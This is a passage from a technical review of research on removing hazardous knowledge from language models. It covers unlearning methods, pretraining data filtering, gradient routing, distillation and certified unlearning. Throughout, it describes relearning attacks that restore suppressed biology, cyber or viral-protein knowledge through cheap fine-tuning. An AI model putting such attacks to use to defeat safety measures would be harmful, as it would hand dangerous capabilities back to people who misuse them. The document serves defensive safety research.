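*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* gives a related explanation. Its researchers calculated the weight change that would make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The same change would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Most of the edit therefore affects representations that many facts share, perhaps including the meaning of "capital". Fine-tuning on any similar facts restores those representations, which also brings back the removed fact.

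The CIR method is designed to leave the shared part alone. In ordinary training, the change to a weight matrix is built from the activations entering it and the gradients at its output. CIR first removes the mean and the leading principal components from each (24 components for activations and 36 for gradients), then builds the weight change from what is left. It also stops once the loss on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. The researchers combined CIR with a loss called MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP's output on hazardous text toward a right angle with its original output.

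In 50 runs, a held-out attack did not restore the accuracy that models lost before this 0.1% threshold, but it reversed most later losses. This could explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5% loss, saw nearly everything return. The threshold came from trial and error on these experiments, so it may differ for other models.

On the cybersecurity questions, CIR reportedly reduced accuracy, measured after the attack, 30 times as much as the best alternative did. The ratio is large mainly because the alternative had almost no lasting effect. Accuracy can fall only about 33 points from the original model's score before it reaches the level of random guessing, so the alternative's lasting reduction was about one point at most.

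Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with minor component unlearning (MCU), their method for steering unlearning away from the dominant components. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that can be disturbed with little change in the loss. The table shows accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered fraction |
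|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 0.98 |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 0.90 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 0.76 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 0.94 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 0.45 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 0.18 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 0.07 |

Xiao and colleagues favour the combination with MCU, which has a recovered fraction of 5.7/31.7, or 0.18. The version with SAM did better here but worse on biology and on the dates of events. The ranking of the last two rows is uncertain because it is based on only about 40 questions, a fifth of the 203 on cybersecurity. The fraction for MLP breaking with CIR is too high, because unlearning had pushed the model's accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, and the rise back to 25% is not recovered knowledge.

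Even so, the gap between 0.90 and 0.18 is large. All these methods started from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the number of copies of the facts it holds cannot explain why one method's effect lasted and another's did not.

CIR's selectivity may leave some knowledge intact in other languages. In the Llama model, unlearning the capital of France in English had 54% as strong an effect on the German version of the sentence and 48% on the Spanish, but only 16% on the Russian and 4% on the Portuguese. This is one of the few direct signs that a model handles the same fact partly through different weights in different languages. The held-out attacks used English, so they would not have detected knowledge that survived in other languages.

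### Training against a simulated attacker

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, use the unlearning process to prepare the model for later attempts to relearn the removed knowledge. Their method regularly copies the model and trains the copy, called the adversary, on the forget set. It then calculates the unlearning gradient from the adversary and applies it to the main model. They suspect that ordinary unlearning makes the relevant parts of a network dormant, so that further unlearning can't reach them. Training the adversary would reactivate those parts and allow unlearning to continue.

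MUDMAN also masks disruptive changes. If g_u is the unlearning gradient for a weight and g_r is the gradient for preserving other abilities, the method uses

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and g = 0 otherwise.

Each remaining change therefore moves a weight in a direction that should also improve performance on the retain set. Finally, MUDMAN keeps the overall size of the gradient constant, because the gradient otherwise shrinks late in unlearning.

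Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement over an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. Masking accounted for most of the improvement. However, they retrained the models on a collection of biology texts and then tested them on WMDP questions rather than held-out facts, so the retraining could have taught the models some of the answers. They also chose each method's settings in searches of hundreds of trials, all against the same fixed attack, and a different attack might recover more knowledge.

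Knowledge that fine-tuning fails to restore may still be in the model. MUDMAN worked best when it changed the weights that feed into MLP neurons, probably because training cannot update the weights around a neuron that never activates. A fact stored in those weights could remain undetected through a relearning attack, but an attacker who reactivated the neuron by hand might recover it.

### Building several blocks

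Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, hypothesize that unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten facts. Fine-tuning the model on some of those facts would then disable the mechanism and bring back the rest. If so, forcing the model to build several separate mechanisms should prevent relearning some facts from restoring the others.

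One method divides the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage needs a mechanism that suppresses A but not B or C, so relearning C should leave that mechanism in place.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions for Zephyr-7B after relearning one part, either from multiple-choice questions or from ordinary text.

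| Relearned and tested parts | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearn C, test A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| Relearn B, test A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| Relearn A, test C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

After layered unlearning, relearning C from questions brought back almost none of A, but relearning A brought back C at least as well as before. The barrier works in only one direction, as the hypothesis predicts if the later stages add mechanisms that cover several parts at once. An attacker who has examples from A, the first part, can therefore get past it.

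The result of a relearning test can depend on whether the model relearns from questions or from ordinary text. After relearning C from questions, the layered model scored 26% on A, which suggested that A had been removed. After relearning C from ordinary text, the same model scored 36%, so some of A had probably survived. Deeb and Roger anticipated this weakness, noting that relearning some facts may not reveal the others if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model.

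### Spare copies or one copy behind a block

Fast recovery could mean that unlearning destroyed one copy of a fact and missed another, or that it left the only copy intact and blocked its route to the output. The second explanation better fits the recovery of held-out facts, which were not used in fine-tuning. If the same block hides all the facts, fine-tuning on a few of them removes it for the rest. If unlearning had instead missed a copy that later layers normally use, the model would have kept giving the answer, and its score would not have fallen. A spare copy can therefore explain the recovery only if it was dormant and fine-tuning on different facts activated it.

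Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew that unlearning had blocked the knowledge without erasing it. They taught Llama invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so unlearning could not alter the stored facts. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays but was 82% on the ones the model was meant to keep. Relearning some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Blocking knowledge can therefore produce both the low score and the rapid return, although ordinary unlearning can change every layer and may work differently.

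Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for a block in models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. They estimated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer as

influence = activation × (change in the answer's probability per unit change in activation).

After unlearning, other neurons came to oppose the answer, and in most cases this change was larger than any loss of influence among the neurons that supported it. The supporting neurons should have lost influence if unlearning had erased the knowledge.

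They then added a penalty that discourages this new opposition. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, relearning a tenth of the forget set after ordinary gradient difference raised accuracy on other forgotten facts from zero to 48%. With the penalty, accuracy reached only 15%. In a Qwen model of the same size, it reached 28% without the penalty and 5% with it. The low values may partly reflect luck, because the test seems to count only questions that the unlearned model got wrong, and any disturbance would change some wrong guesses into right ones. Relearning was much less effective when the penalty prevented a block from forming, as one would expect if the block explained most of the recovery.

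The evidence from layered unlearning supports the same conclusion, since changing how the block forms affected recovery even though the original model was the same. This evidence doesn't rule out spare copies. They might matter only after a method destroys the main copy, which most current methods apparently don't do.

Deleting the knowledge, instead of training the model to withhold it, would separate the two explanations. A researcher could find the smallest set of weights whose removal makes a model fail on a group of facts, then fix those weights at zero. The next step would be to fine-tune the remaining weights on half the facts and test the model on the other half. Because the deleted weights could not recover, any held-out facts that returned would have to come from information elsewhere in the model. If none returned, the deleted weights probably held the only usable copy.

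The experiment would need two controls. The first is to check that the model still recalls similar facts outside the group. If it doesn't, the deletion may have damaged its general ability to recall facts, which fine-tuning then repairs. The second is to delete the same weights from a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning and relearning. If the recovered facts disappear again, the model had gone back to using its original copy, and if they remain, it had switched to another. Repeating the deletion until no held-out facts return would give an estimate of how many copies the model can use.

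### Relearning speed and model size

None of the experiments described here measured how fast models of different sizes in one family relearn the same held-out facts. Most used a single size, usually 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sondej and colleagues tested models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters, but each came from a different family. Boglioni and colleagues recovered fewer personal details from their 7B model than from their 1B model, but they did not measure how quickly the details came back.

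The closest evidence on a trend with model size comes from a test for traces of memorisation in models that had not undergone unlearning. Rupa and Andy measured their memorisation probe's accuracy on passages it had not seen, then subtracted its accuracy at telling two unmemorised paraphrases apart. The difference was 0.32 in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 0.28 at 160 million, 0.33 at 410 million and 0.27 at 1 billion, with no clear rise or fall. This indicates how distinguishable memorised text is within a model, which may not correspond to the number of copies or the speed of relearning.

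A direct measurement would use models of different sizes from one family that were equally accurate on the same facts before removal and lost the same amount of accuracy. Researchers would tune the learning rate for each size, then count the training steps each model needs to regain half of the lost accuracy. They would compare that count with how quickly each model learns new facts of the same kind.

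Even a clear trend toward faster relearning in larger models would have more than one explanation. In Xiao and colleagues' formula, relearning reverses half the change along a component after 0.69/(cσ²) steps, which is 14 steps for the dominant component in the earlier example and about 1,400 for the minor one. If larger models concentrate more of their variance in a few dominant components, they could relearn faster with the same number of copies as smaller ones. Researchers would therefore need to measure relearning speed alongside the deletion experiment, using the same facts and models.

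## Keeping knowledge out, or in one place, during training

A developer does not need to find every copy of a fact if the model never forms any. The most direct way to prevent copies is to delete the relevant documents before training. A developer can also confine the knowledge to a few weights during training and then delete those weights, or train a new model to imitate one that has undergone unlearning.

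### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without a filter for hazardous biology. A language model compiled a blocklist of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, and about 92% of documents passed. A small classifier then scored the flagged documents, and those with low scores went back into the training data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

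The filtered models scored at chance on WMDP's biology questions when they scored each answer without seeing the others, and they did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. On the stricter multiple-choice set, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking, a low-rank edit made after training, uses adapters in six layers to turn the activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original directions.

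Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly made circuit breaking, a low-rank edit to the weights, ineffective, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. These results come from a single model size, so they cannot show a trend across sizes. The team released the models, which other researchers reanalysed in 2026.

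Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

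(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing on the hazardous questions, so there was little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. Chen and colleagues did not test how the filtered model responded to fine-tuning. They found that a classifier that does well in tests can still do badly at filtering real training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was their best classifier on synthetic documents, but using it as a second check on the real training data slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions.

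### The effect of filtering in larger models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering either whole documents or individual tokens. To filter tokens, they either let the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

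An unfiltered model needed less computation than a filtered one to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the difference was a factor of over 7,000 for replacing tokens and about 30 for filtering documents. Both factors grew with model size.

A model can still recognise a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Linear probes distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well in Rathi and Radford's filtered models as in their unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. Detecting a topic with a probe is therefore not evidence that the model has stored facts about it.

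Filtering also had a larger effect in larger protein language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, while their loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats.

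Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models could rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The average rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gains were almost equal, at 0.232 and 0.231. The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, it lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A filter can look effective on average while barely affecting some of the viruses a developer is worried about.

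Filtering has a larger effect on larger models when each is compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Maiwald and colleagues attribute this to unfiltered models improving faster with size than filtered ones. A large filtered model may still know more about the forbidden subject than a small filtered one, because it can draw on more of what it learned about other subjects.

### The cost of putting the knowledge back

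An attacker who has the missing data can teach it to a filtered model. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. Fine-tuning the largest model took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 of rented computing. They estimate that one fine-tuning attack of the length O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $50. Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data. That is realistic for proteins, since most of the sequences are public, but may not be for other hazardous material.

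This recovery differs from the return of held-out facts after unlearning. The fine-tuning data contained what the models had missed, so fast recovery shows how quickly they learn, not whether they contain hidden copies.

The compute needed for recovery rose with model size, from 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters to 4.1–4.6 at 650 million and 14–24 at 3 billion. Part of the increase is because larger models need more compute per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million one, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens.

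Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of their original training, which looks like the opposite trend. But they trained larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount at every size. The share in Rathi and Radford's study could therefore fall even if the absolute amount of fine-tuning rose.

Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to models of each size, a rare comparison of relearning across sizes. As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo RMU, measured as a share of original training, fell faster than the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing the replacement of medical tokens took 13 times as many.

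Larger models learn faster, which should help an attacker against filtered models too, so the steeper decline for RMU suggests that something left in the weights becomes easier to use as models grow. That could be a larger number of copies, which would fit the redundancy argument, but it could equally be one intact copy behind a block that is easier to remove. The test used medical text for both fine-tuning and evaluation, so it does not show that specific held-out facts returned.

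### Released models that report filtering

Several developers say they filter training data, but they disclose little about how. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model describes filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites reports on this model and on Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as evidence that filtering is becoming more common.

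In the statements O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, no developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the effectiveness of these measures is not publicly known. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether filtering made a particular released model safer.

Developers of biology models are more specific about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, while ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such models, and that common techniques can recover it. This knowledge may come from related sequences left in the training data, since the developers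 removed the dangerous genomes. It is unclear how much Evo 2's filter achieved, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

### Documents that a filter misses

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of removing redundant representations from the weights, but the data may state the same fact many times. If 1,000 documents state a fact and a filter catches 98% of them, 20 remain. With ten times as many such documents, 200 remain. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence from deliberately poisoned training data that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models with larger training sets may therefore need more accurate filters.

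Making a filter stricter removes more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the documents in its target category, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to that category. The filter also labels whole documents, and a harmless article can contain a few sentences of hazardous detail.

### Reserving weights for the unwanted knowledge

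Gradient routing is a family of training methods that control which weights learn from which data. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted domain. In their largest model, with 254 million parameters, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. What happens next depends on the label of each training text:

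| Training text | Weights that process it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted domain | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as anything else | Shared only | Shared only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For text from the unwanted domain, the method calculates the gradients for all weights as usual, then sets those for the shared weights to zero. For other labelled text, it switches the reserved weights off, which trains the shared weights to work without them. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

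Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted domain. They compared it with RMU and with two filters. One removed biology articles and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
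|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Broader filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM's result is partly due to its model being weaker on general text. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that did equally well on general text, it recovered biology knowledge at about the same pace as the model with the biology filter. That is still far slower than a model treated with RMU. If the shared weights had kept a usable copy of the biology knowledge, fine-tuning should have restored it sooner.

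### How much leaks into the shared weights

Unlabelled text from the unwanted domain can still teach the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this with models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted domain. They defined

leakage = E / U,

where U is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in training, and E is the number of Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish. For the 64-million-parameter model, with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, U was 144 million and E was 965,000, so leakage was 0.007. For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed text in the ordinary way.

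Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size, it stayed below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The reserved part was the same size in every model, so the larger models had more shared weights where a second copy could have formed, yet less Spanish ended up there.

One likely reason is that the reserved weights learn Spanish early from the labelled text. The error that drives learning is roughly one minus the probability of the correct token. If the reserved weights raise that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the error falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the shared weights have less to learn. Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, an effect called absorption.

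These models are very small, and Spanish is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from medicine. The larger models also trained on more text, so the reserved weights had more labelled Spanish to learn from. A fixed number of reserved weights might eventually be too small to hold everything in the domain.

### Replication at up to 5 billion parameters

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method called GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a separate module of neurons to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can delete any combination of modules after training, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

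Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to match the loss of the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. On the removed subjects, the ratio fell as models grew, and GRAM stayed close to data filtering at every size. They caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms.

In the main experiment, which used an 800-million-parameter model, the shared weights also learned from about half of the batches on each special subject. Deleting the module still removed knowledge of the subject about as well as filtering did. Training on this data therefore did not create a full second copy of the knowledge in the shared weights, perhaps because the module was always active during those batches and the shared weights came to depend on it.

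When half of the training data had no labels, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM was clearly better, but 0.60 is still far from complete removal. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

The trend with size does not extend Shilov and colleagues' leakage result, because the GRAM modules grew with the model, each always having 10% as many parameters as the ordinary MLPs. No one has tested whether a small reserved part of fixed size would be enough in a model with billions of parameters. The fine-tuning attack was also light, using about 0.5 million tokens compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models.

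Roland and colleagues also trained a model without the special subjects, froze it, and taught each subject to a separate low-rank adapter. Deleting an adapter removed its subject about as well as deleting a GRAM module did. A low-rank change can therefore hold much of what a model learns about a subject, and deleting that change removes the knowledge when the rest of the model never learned the subject.

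### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to separate what a model does from what its weights contain. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

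Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly on both Korean and English text. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the fresh student, which learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave alike when only one still has the knowledge.

In practice a developer has no ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues used teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning. Fresh students also resisted relearning much better than these teachers did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

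A fresh student leaves suppressed knowledge behind because it receives only the teacher's outputs. Let Y be the answer to a question, O the teacher's outputs on the training texts and S the student's final weights. If the texts do not themselves reveal Y, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(O; Y),

where I is mutual information. Any number of copies can sit in the teacher's weights, but they cannot reach the student unless they affect the outputs.

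A teacher's outputs include probabilities for answers it never gives. If an unlearned teacher assigned 3% to the correct year and 1% to each wrong one, a student could learn that difference. This might help explain why students did best when the unlearning method had pushed the outputs for unwanted text towards equal probabilities. In arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division, RMU gave a weaker result. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the RMU teacher, which had forgotten less and lost more of its other skills.

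Distillation removes only knowledge that unlearning has suppressed in every format, so larger models may pass on knowledge they still reveal in some formats. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, larger models stopped answering questions about invented people but could still complete biographies of them. A student trained on a wide range of text could learn those facts from the teacher's completions, and a developer who tested only question answering would miss the problem.

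Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ holds the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its scale. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair longer. The strongest setting was as robust as retraining on filtered data and took 60–80% of the computation.

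The method, UNDO, was less impressive on a released model. In Gemma-2-2B it slowed relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

### Costs, labels and what the methods imply about redundancy

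The methods differ most in when a developer has to decide what to remove, and in how much data someone has to label.

| Method | Computation | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | A full training run for each version of the model | The whole training set |
| SGTM | One run, with a penalty of 5–6% on general knowledge | As much of the unwanted domain as possible, and some other text |
| UNDO | 60–80% of a filtered run, after the original run | About 0.01% of the training data |

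Filtering is the cheapest choice for a developer who has not yet trained a model and wants only one version. For an existing model, distillation avoids labelling the whole training set but costs far more than ordinary unlearning. SGTM and GRAM suit a developer who wants both a restricted and a full version, although nobody has shown how either interacts with the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

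Success with filtering or distillation is little evidence about whether redundancy is inevitable. A filtered model has no copies of the knowledge because it never learned the material, and a new student model starts with none, however many its teacher had. SGTM and GRAM are more informative because the model learns the unwanted subject and the developer then deletes it from a known place. Their results suggest that spare copies result from ordinary training, in which every text can update every weight, and that a different training procedure can largely prevent them.

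None of the methods stops a model from inferring some of the missing knowledge from what it was allowed to learn. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only measurements on non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, even though it had seen no viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned on the same data, and stayed ahead by 0.091 in average rank correlation.

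## Why no single measurement certifies removal

Data filtering and distillation both aim to produce a model that never learned the hazardous material. Several formal definitions make that aim precise, either by comparing an edited model with a retrained one or by measuring the information the edited model still holds. A proof that a model meets such a definition would be stronger evidence of removal than a passed test, because it would cover every copy of a fact, including copies nobody has found. But no one can yet prove this for large language models, and even a model that retains none of the information may relearn it quickly.

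### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning is a precise form of approximate unlearning, which requires the unlearned model to come from nearly the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, borrowed the test from differential privacy, a way of limiting what a model reveals about any one training example. If M is the unlearned model and R the retrained one, the guarantee is that for every set T of possible models,

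P(M ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ T) + δ and P(R ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M ∈ T) + δ.

At ε = δ = 0, the distributions are identical. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely for one model than for the other.

The guarantee also covers anything someone later does to the model. T could be the set of models that regain a hazardous skill within 100 steps of fine-tuning. If retrained models regained the skill 2% of the time, models certified with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 would do so at most 2.3% of the time. Hidden copies that sped up relearning would violate this limit, so redundancy could not defeat a certified method. However, the certified model is only as safe as the retrained one, which may itself relearn the skill quickly.

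A model can have nearly the same weights as one retrained without the removed data and still reveal that the data was there. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects a different weight, which stays at zero if the example is absent. Even if removal shrinks that weight almost to zero, the small value left shows that the example was used. Their method therefore adds random noise during training to hide the error that remains after removal moves the weights close to where retraining would have put them. In a scene classifier, supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, and each removal was over 250 times faster than retraining. But they certified removal only for a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, and their method does not support losses with many local minima, such as those of language models.

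### Noise in large models

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the approach to deep networks by adding normal noise to every weight, with standard deviation

σ ≥ (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, σ must be at least 4.3Δ. Noise on d weights has a typical total length of σ√d, so in a model with 7 billion parameters it would be about 360,000 times as long as the error it hides. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) derives an error bound that also grows with σ√d.

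More parameters do not always make certification harder. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan et al., 2024) proves that a developer can delete a fixed fraction of the data at any model size if the loss has a single minimum. The method fits the retained data so precisely that it needs little noise. With differentially private training alone, the number of examples a developer can delete shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of parameters.

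However, a language model's loss does not have a single minimum, and the result also assumes that the forget set resembles the rest of the data. When it does not, the same method can fail to remove even one example in the worst case. Specialised weapons research may well be that different from ordinary text. Allouah and colleagues offer a more robust method for such data. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that formal guarantees remain elusive for networks of this size.

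A certificate with small but non-zero ε and δ also allows differences on unusual inputs. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a certified classifier and a retrained one can disagree on slightly altered versions of a forgotten example. In its tests of unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, over 7% of the forgotten images left traces that appeared only after such alterations.

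### Which retrained model to match

Comparison with a retrained model assumes that retraining would produce one definite model. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows how this assumption fails when a model has enough parameters that many different settings of them fit the training data perfectly.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The example to be retained has input (1, 0) and answer 1, and the example to be forgotten has input (0, 1) and answer 5. Training on both gives the weights (1, 5), which fit the retained example perfectly, as does every other pair (1, w₂). If any model that best fits the retained data counts as retrained, the original model qualifies without any change, even though w₂ = 5 is the answer to be forgotten. Block and colleagues also prove that common unlearning updates only add noise to such a model, because the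 loss has zero gradient on every example the model fits perfectly.

They propose the simplest model that fits the retained data as the target:

minimise R(θ) among all θ that minimise the loss on the retained data,

where R measures complexity. If R is the squared length of the weight vector, the target in the example is (1, 0), which contains nothing about the forgotten answer. But actual retraining might not arrive there. If w₂ started at 0.3, it would stay at 0.3, because the retained example never changes it. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) asks for closeness to a "suitable" retraining procedure, and someone has to decide which procedure is suitable.

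The problem can grow with model size. In a linear model with d weights and n independent retained examples, the solutions that fit every example exactly form a space of d − n dimensions, so a larger model trained on the same data has a larger space of solutions. Language models fit this description only loosely because they can have far more training tokens than weights. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on about 80 tokens per parameter. The description is a better fit for facts learned through repeated fine-tuning.

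A model can also have more ways to fit the data without having more copies of a fact. In the example, the forgotten answer is in one weight, and setting that weight to zero removes it. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) found that extra parameters improved classifiers' scores on tests of unlearning. Unlearning can therefore have a less definite target in a larger model and still be easier in practice.

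### Training order and missing data

The effect of unlearning also depends on the order in which a model learned its training data. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, placing the one to be forgotten first, second, third or last. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to each version of a model, using gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO on only the dataset to be forgotten. The versions diverged within a few steps. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the order. Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the model had learned the material last.

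Yu and colleagues conclude that a method that sees only the forget set and ignores training history cannot make all these models match a single retrained one. A developer could instead retrain a separate target for each model, using that model's training order, but the method would then need to know that order.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that even a fixed training procedure may not be enough. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen will store 3 whether it was trained on 3 and 4 or on 3 and 9. After a request to delete 3, it should store 4 in the first case and 9 in the second, but a method given only the stored 3 and the request cannot tell which. To handle such requests, a model has to memorise more about its training data than ordinary learning requires. Extra stored information can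 therefore help a developer reproduce the model that retraining would give, whereas in the redundancy argument it is only an obstacle.

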